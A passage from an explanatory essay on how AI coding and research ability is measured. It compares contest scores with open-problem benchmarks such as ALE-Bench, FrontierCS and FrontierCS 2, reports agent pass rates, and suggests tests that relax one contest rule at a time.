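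On the same day, OpenAI released an AI solution to a famous problem in linear programming. Linear programming is the task of finding the best plan under a set of linear limits, such as the cheapest diet that supplies enough of every nutrient. Researchers had looked for decades for an efficient algorithm whose number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the input numbers have, and the AI solution provides one. Sophie Huiberts, who works on optimisation, explains the result in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026).

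To get these results, the AI systems at OpenAI had to work without knowing whether a solution existed, and they had to prove that their methods always work. No contest tests this. A contestant knows that the organisers have a solution that fits the time limit, and if the limits allow 200,000 numbers, the contestant can even guess roughly how fast the solution has to be. The contestant's program then only has to pass the tests.

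In other ways, the research problems were close to contest problems. Each had an exact statement, and a computer could check the proof for the Fourier transform. The results are therefore strong evidence of ability in algorithms and mathematics, but little evidence of how well an agent handles unclear requirements or writes code that other people have to maintain.

OpenAI's published successes don't show that contest scores predicted the breakthroughs, because a prediction has to be tested on failures too. Contest skill and research skill may both come from larger models and longer training, in which case more practice on contest problems might not lead to more discoveries. To test the prediction, someone would have to record the contest scores of several systems, give them all the same open problems and computing budget, and count how many problems each solved. Systems that already get full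 marks would need a harder contest first.

### Tests that relax one rule at a time

A model that gets 100% on olympiad problems and 26% on FrontierCode may be bad at guessing what people want, at finding its way around a large codebase, or at writing code that others can maintain. The two scores can't show which, because the tests differ in all these respects. Changing one rule of a test at a time is more informative.

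ALE-Bench is a benchmark of heuristic contest problems, like those at the AtCoder finals. These problems have no known best solution, so the system has to decide when further work is no longer worthwhile.

*FrontierCS* (2025) does the same for a wider range of subjects. It has 156 problems with no known best solution, and many of the algorithmic ones are harder variants of contest problems. In an invented example, a town wants to put cameras at as few junctions as possible, with a camera on at least one end of every street. If the streets branch like a tree, dynamic programming finds the smallest number quickly, and the task would suit a contest. If the streets can form loops in any pattern, nobody knows a fast method that always finds the smallest number, but a judge can still score a program by counting its cameras. If the best known answer uses 100 cameras and a program uses 110, the program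 might get 100/110, or about 91%, of the points.

Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write in *FrontierCS 2* that agents remain below the top human experts on these kinds of problem, although OpenAI's win at the 2026 AtCoder heuristic final shows that this is no longer always true. Their benchmark drops the rule that contestants start from scratch. From each of 48 tasks, nearly all based on published research papers, they deleted the part of the code that contained the paper's main idea. The agent has five hours to write a replacement that beats the original.

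For one task, on generating video faster, the replacement must take at most 96% of the original's time and keep the picture quality within narrow limits. The agent can submit as often as it likes and gets a score on development tests. At the end, it has to choose one version, which the judge runs on new tests. Mang and colleagues leave this choice to the agent because choosing is part of a researcher's work. The agent has no internet access, so it can't download the deleted code.

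The best of 12 agents, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, passed 58% of the tasks, and there were 16 tasks that no agent passed. Each agent ran once per task, so the 58% has a standard error of about 7 points. To pass, a replacement has to meet the target on every measure and every new test. Most runs that beat the original's overall score still missed at least one target.

Even this careful grading can overlook the best work. One task involved looking up a database entry without revealing to the server which entry it is. In the original code, every reply includes a check value for each group of entries. The user needs only one of these values, but asking for it alone would reveal the previous lookup. An agent running Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced all the values with two checksums, a technique from disk storage. Two are enough because the user already knows which two groups could have changed and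 can use the checksums to work out the two unknown values. This made the replies much shorter than in any other passing run, but GPT-6.1 Sol scored slightly higher with a far smaller saving. The researchers noticed the idea only when they read the code.

An evaluator can choose among these tests according to the question.

| Question | Test to add to a contest | Contest rule it drops |
|---|---|---|
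| Can the system keep improving an answer when nobody knows the best one? | ALE-Bench or FrontierCS | known solution |
| Can it repair existing code? | repository tasks with hidden tests, such as SWE-bench Verified | short program from scratch |
| Can it improve on published research code? | FrontierCS 2 | known best solution, short program from scratch |
| Would a project accept its changes? | FrontierCode 2.0, or review by the project's maintainers | complete statement, judging by tests alone |
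| Is its code safe to put online? | security tests on the same code | input that always obeys the statement |
| Can people rely on it every time? | repeated runs on close variants | credit for the best attempt |

An evaluator can measure how much unclear requirements matter by giving an agent the same repository task twice, once with a short request and once with every requirement spelled out. The code and the grading stay the same, so any difference in the results must come from the request or from chance. A company that wants to use an agent on its own software will probably learn more from having its own programmers review the agent's changes than from any public benchmark. If they read 50 changes and would merge about half, the standard error of that merge rate is about 7 percentage points. They should also review some human-written changes, without knowing which are which, because the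 maintainers in METR's study rejected almost a third of the human-written changes they reviewed.

None of these tests follows a project for weeks. FrontierCS 2 stops after five hours, as an ICPC contest does. A test of long projects would have to make the agent work with the results of its own earlier decisions. For example, the shop owner could first ask for total sales between two dates, then for a way to correct old sales, and then for separate totals by region. An agent that had built its program around prefix sums would handle the first request well, but for the second it would have to update every later sum each time an old sale was corrected.
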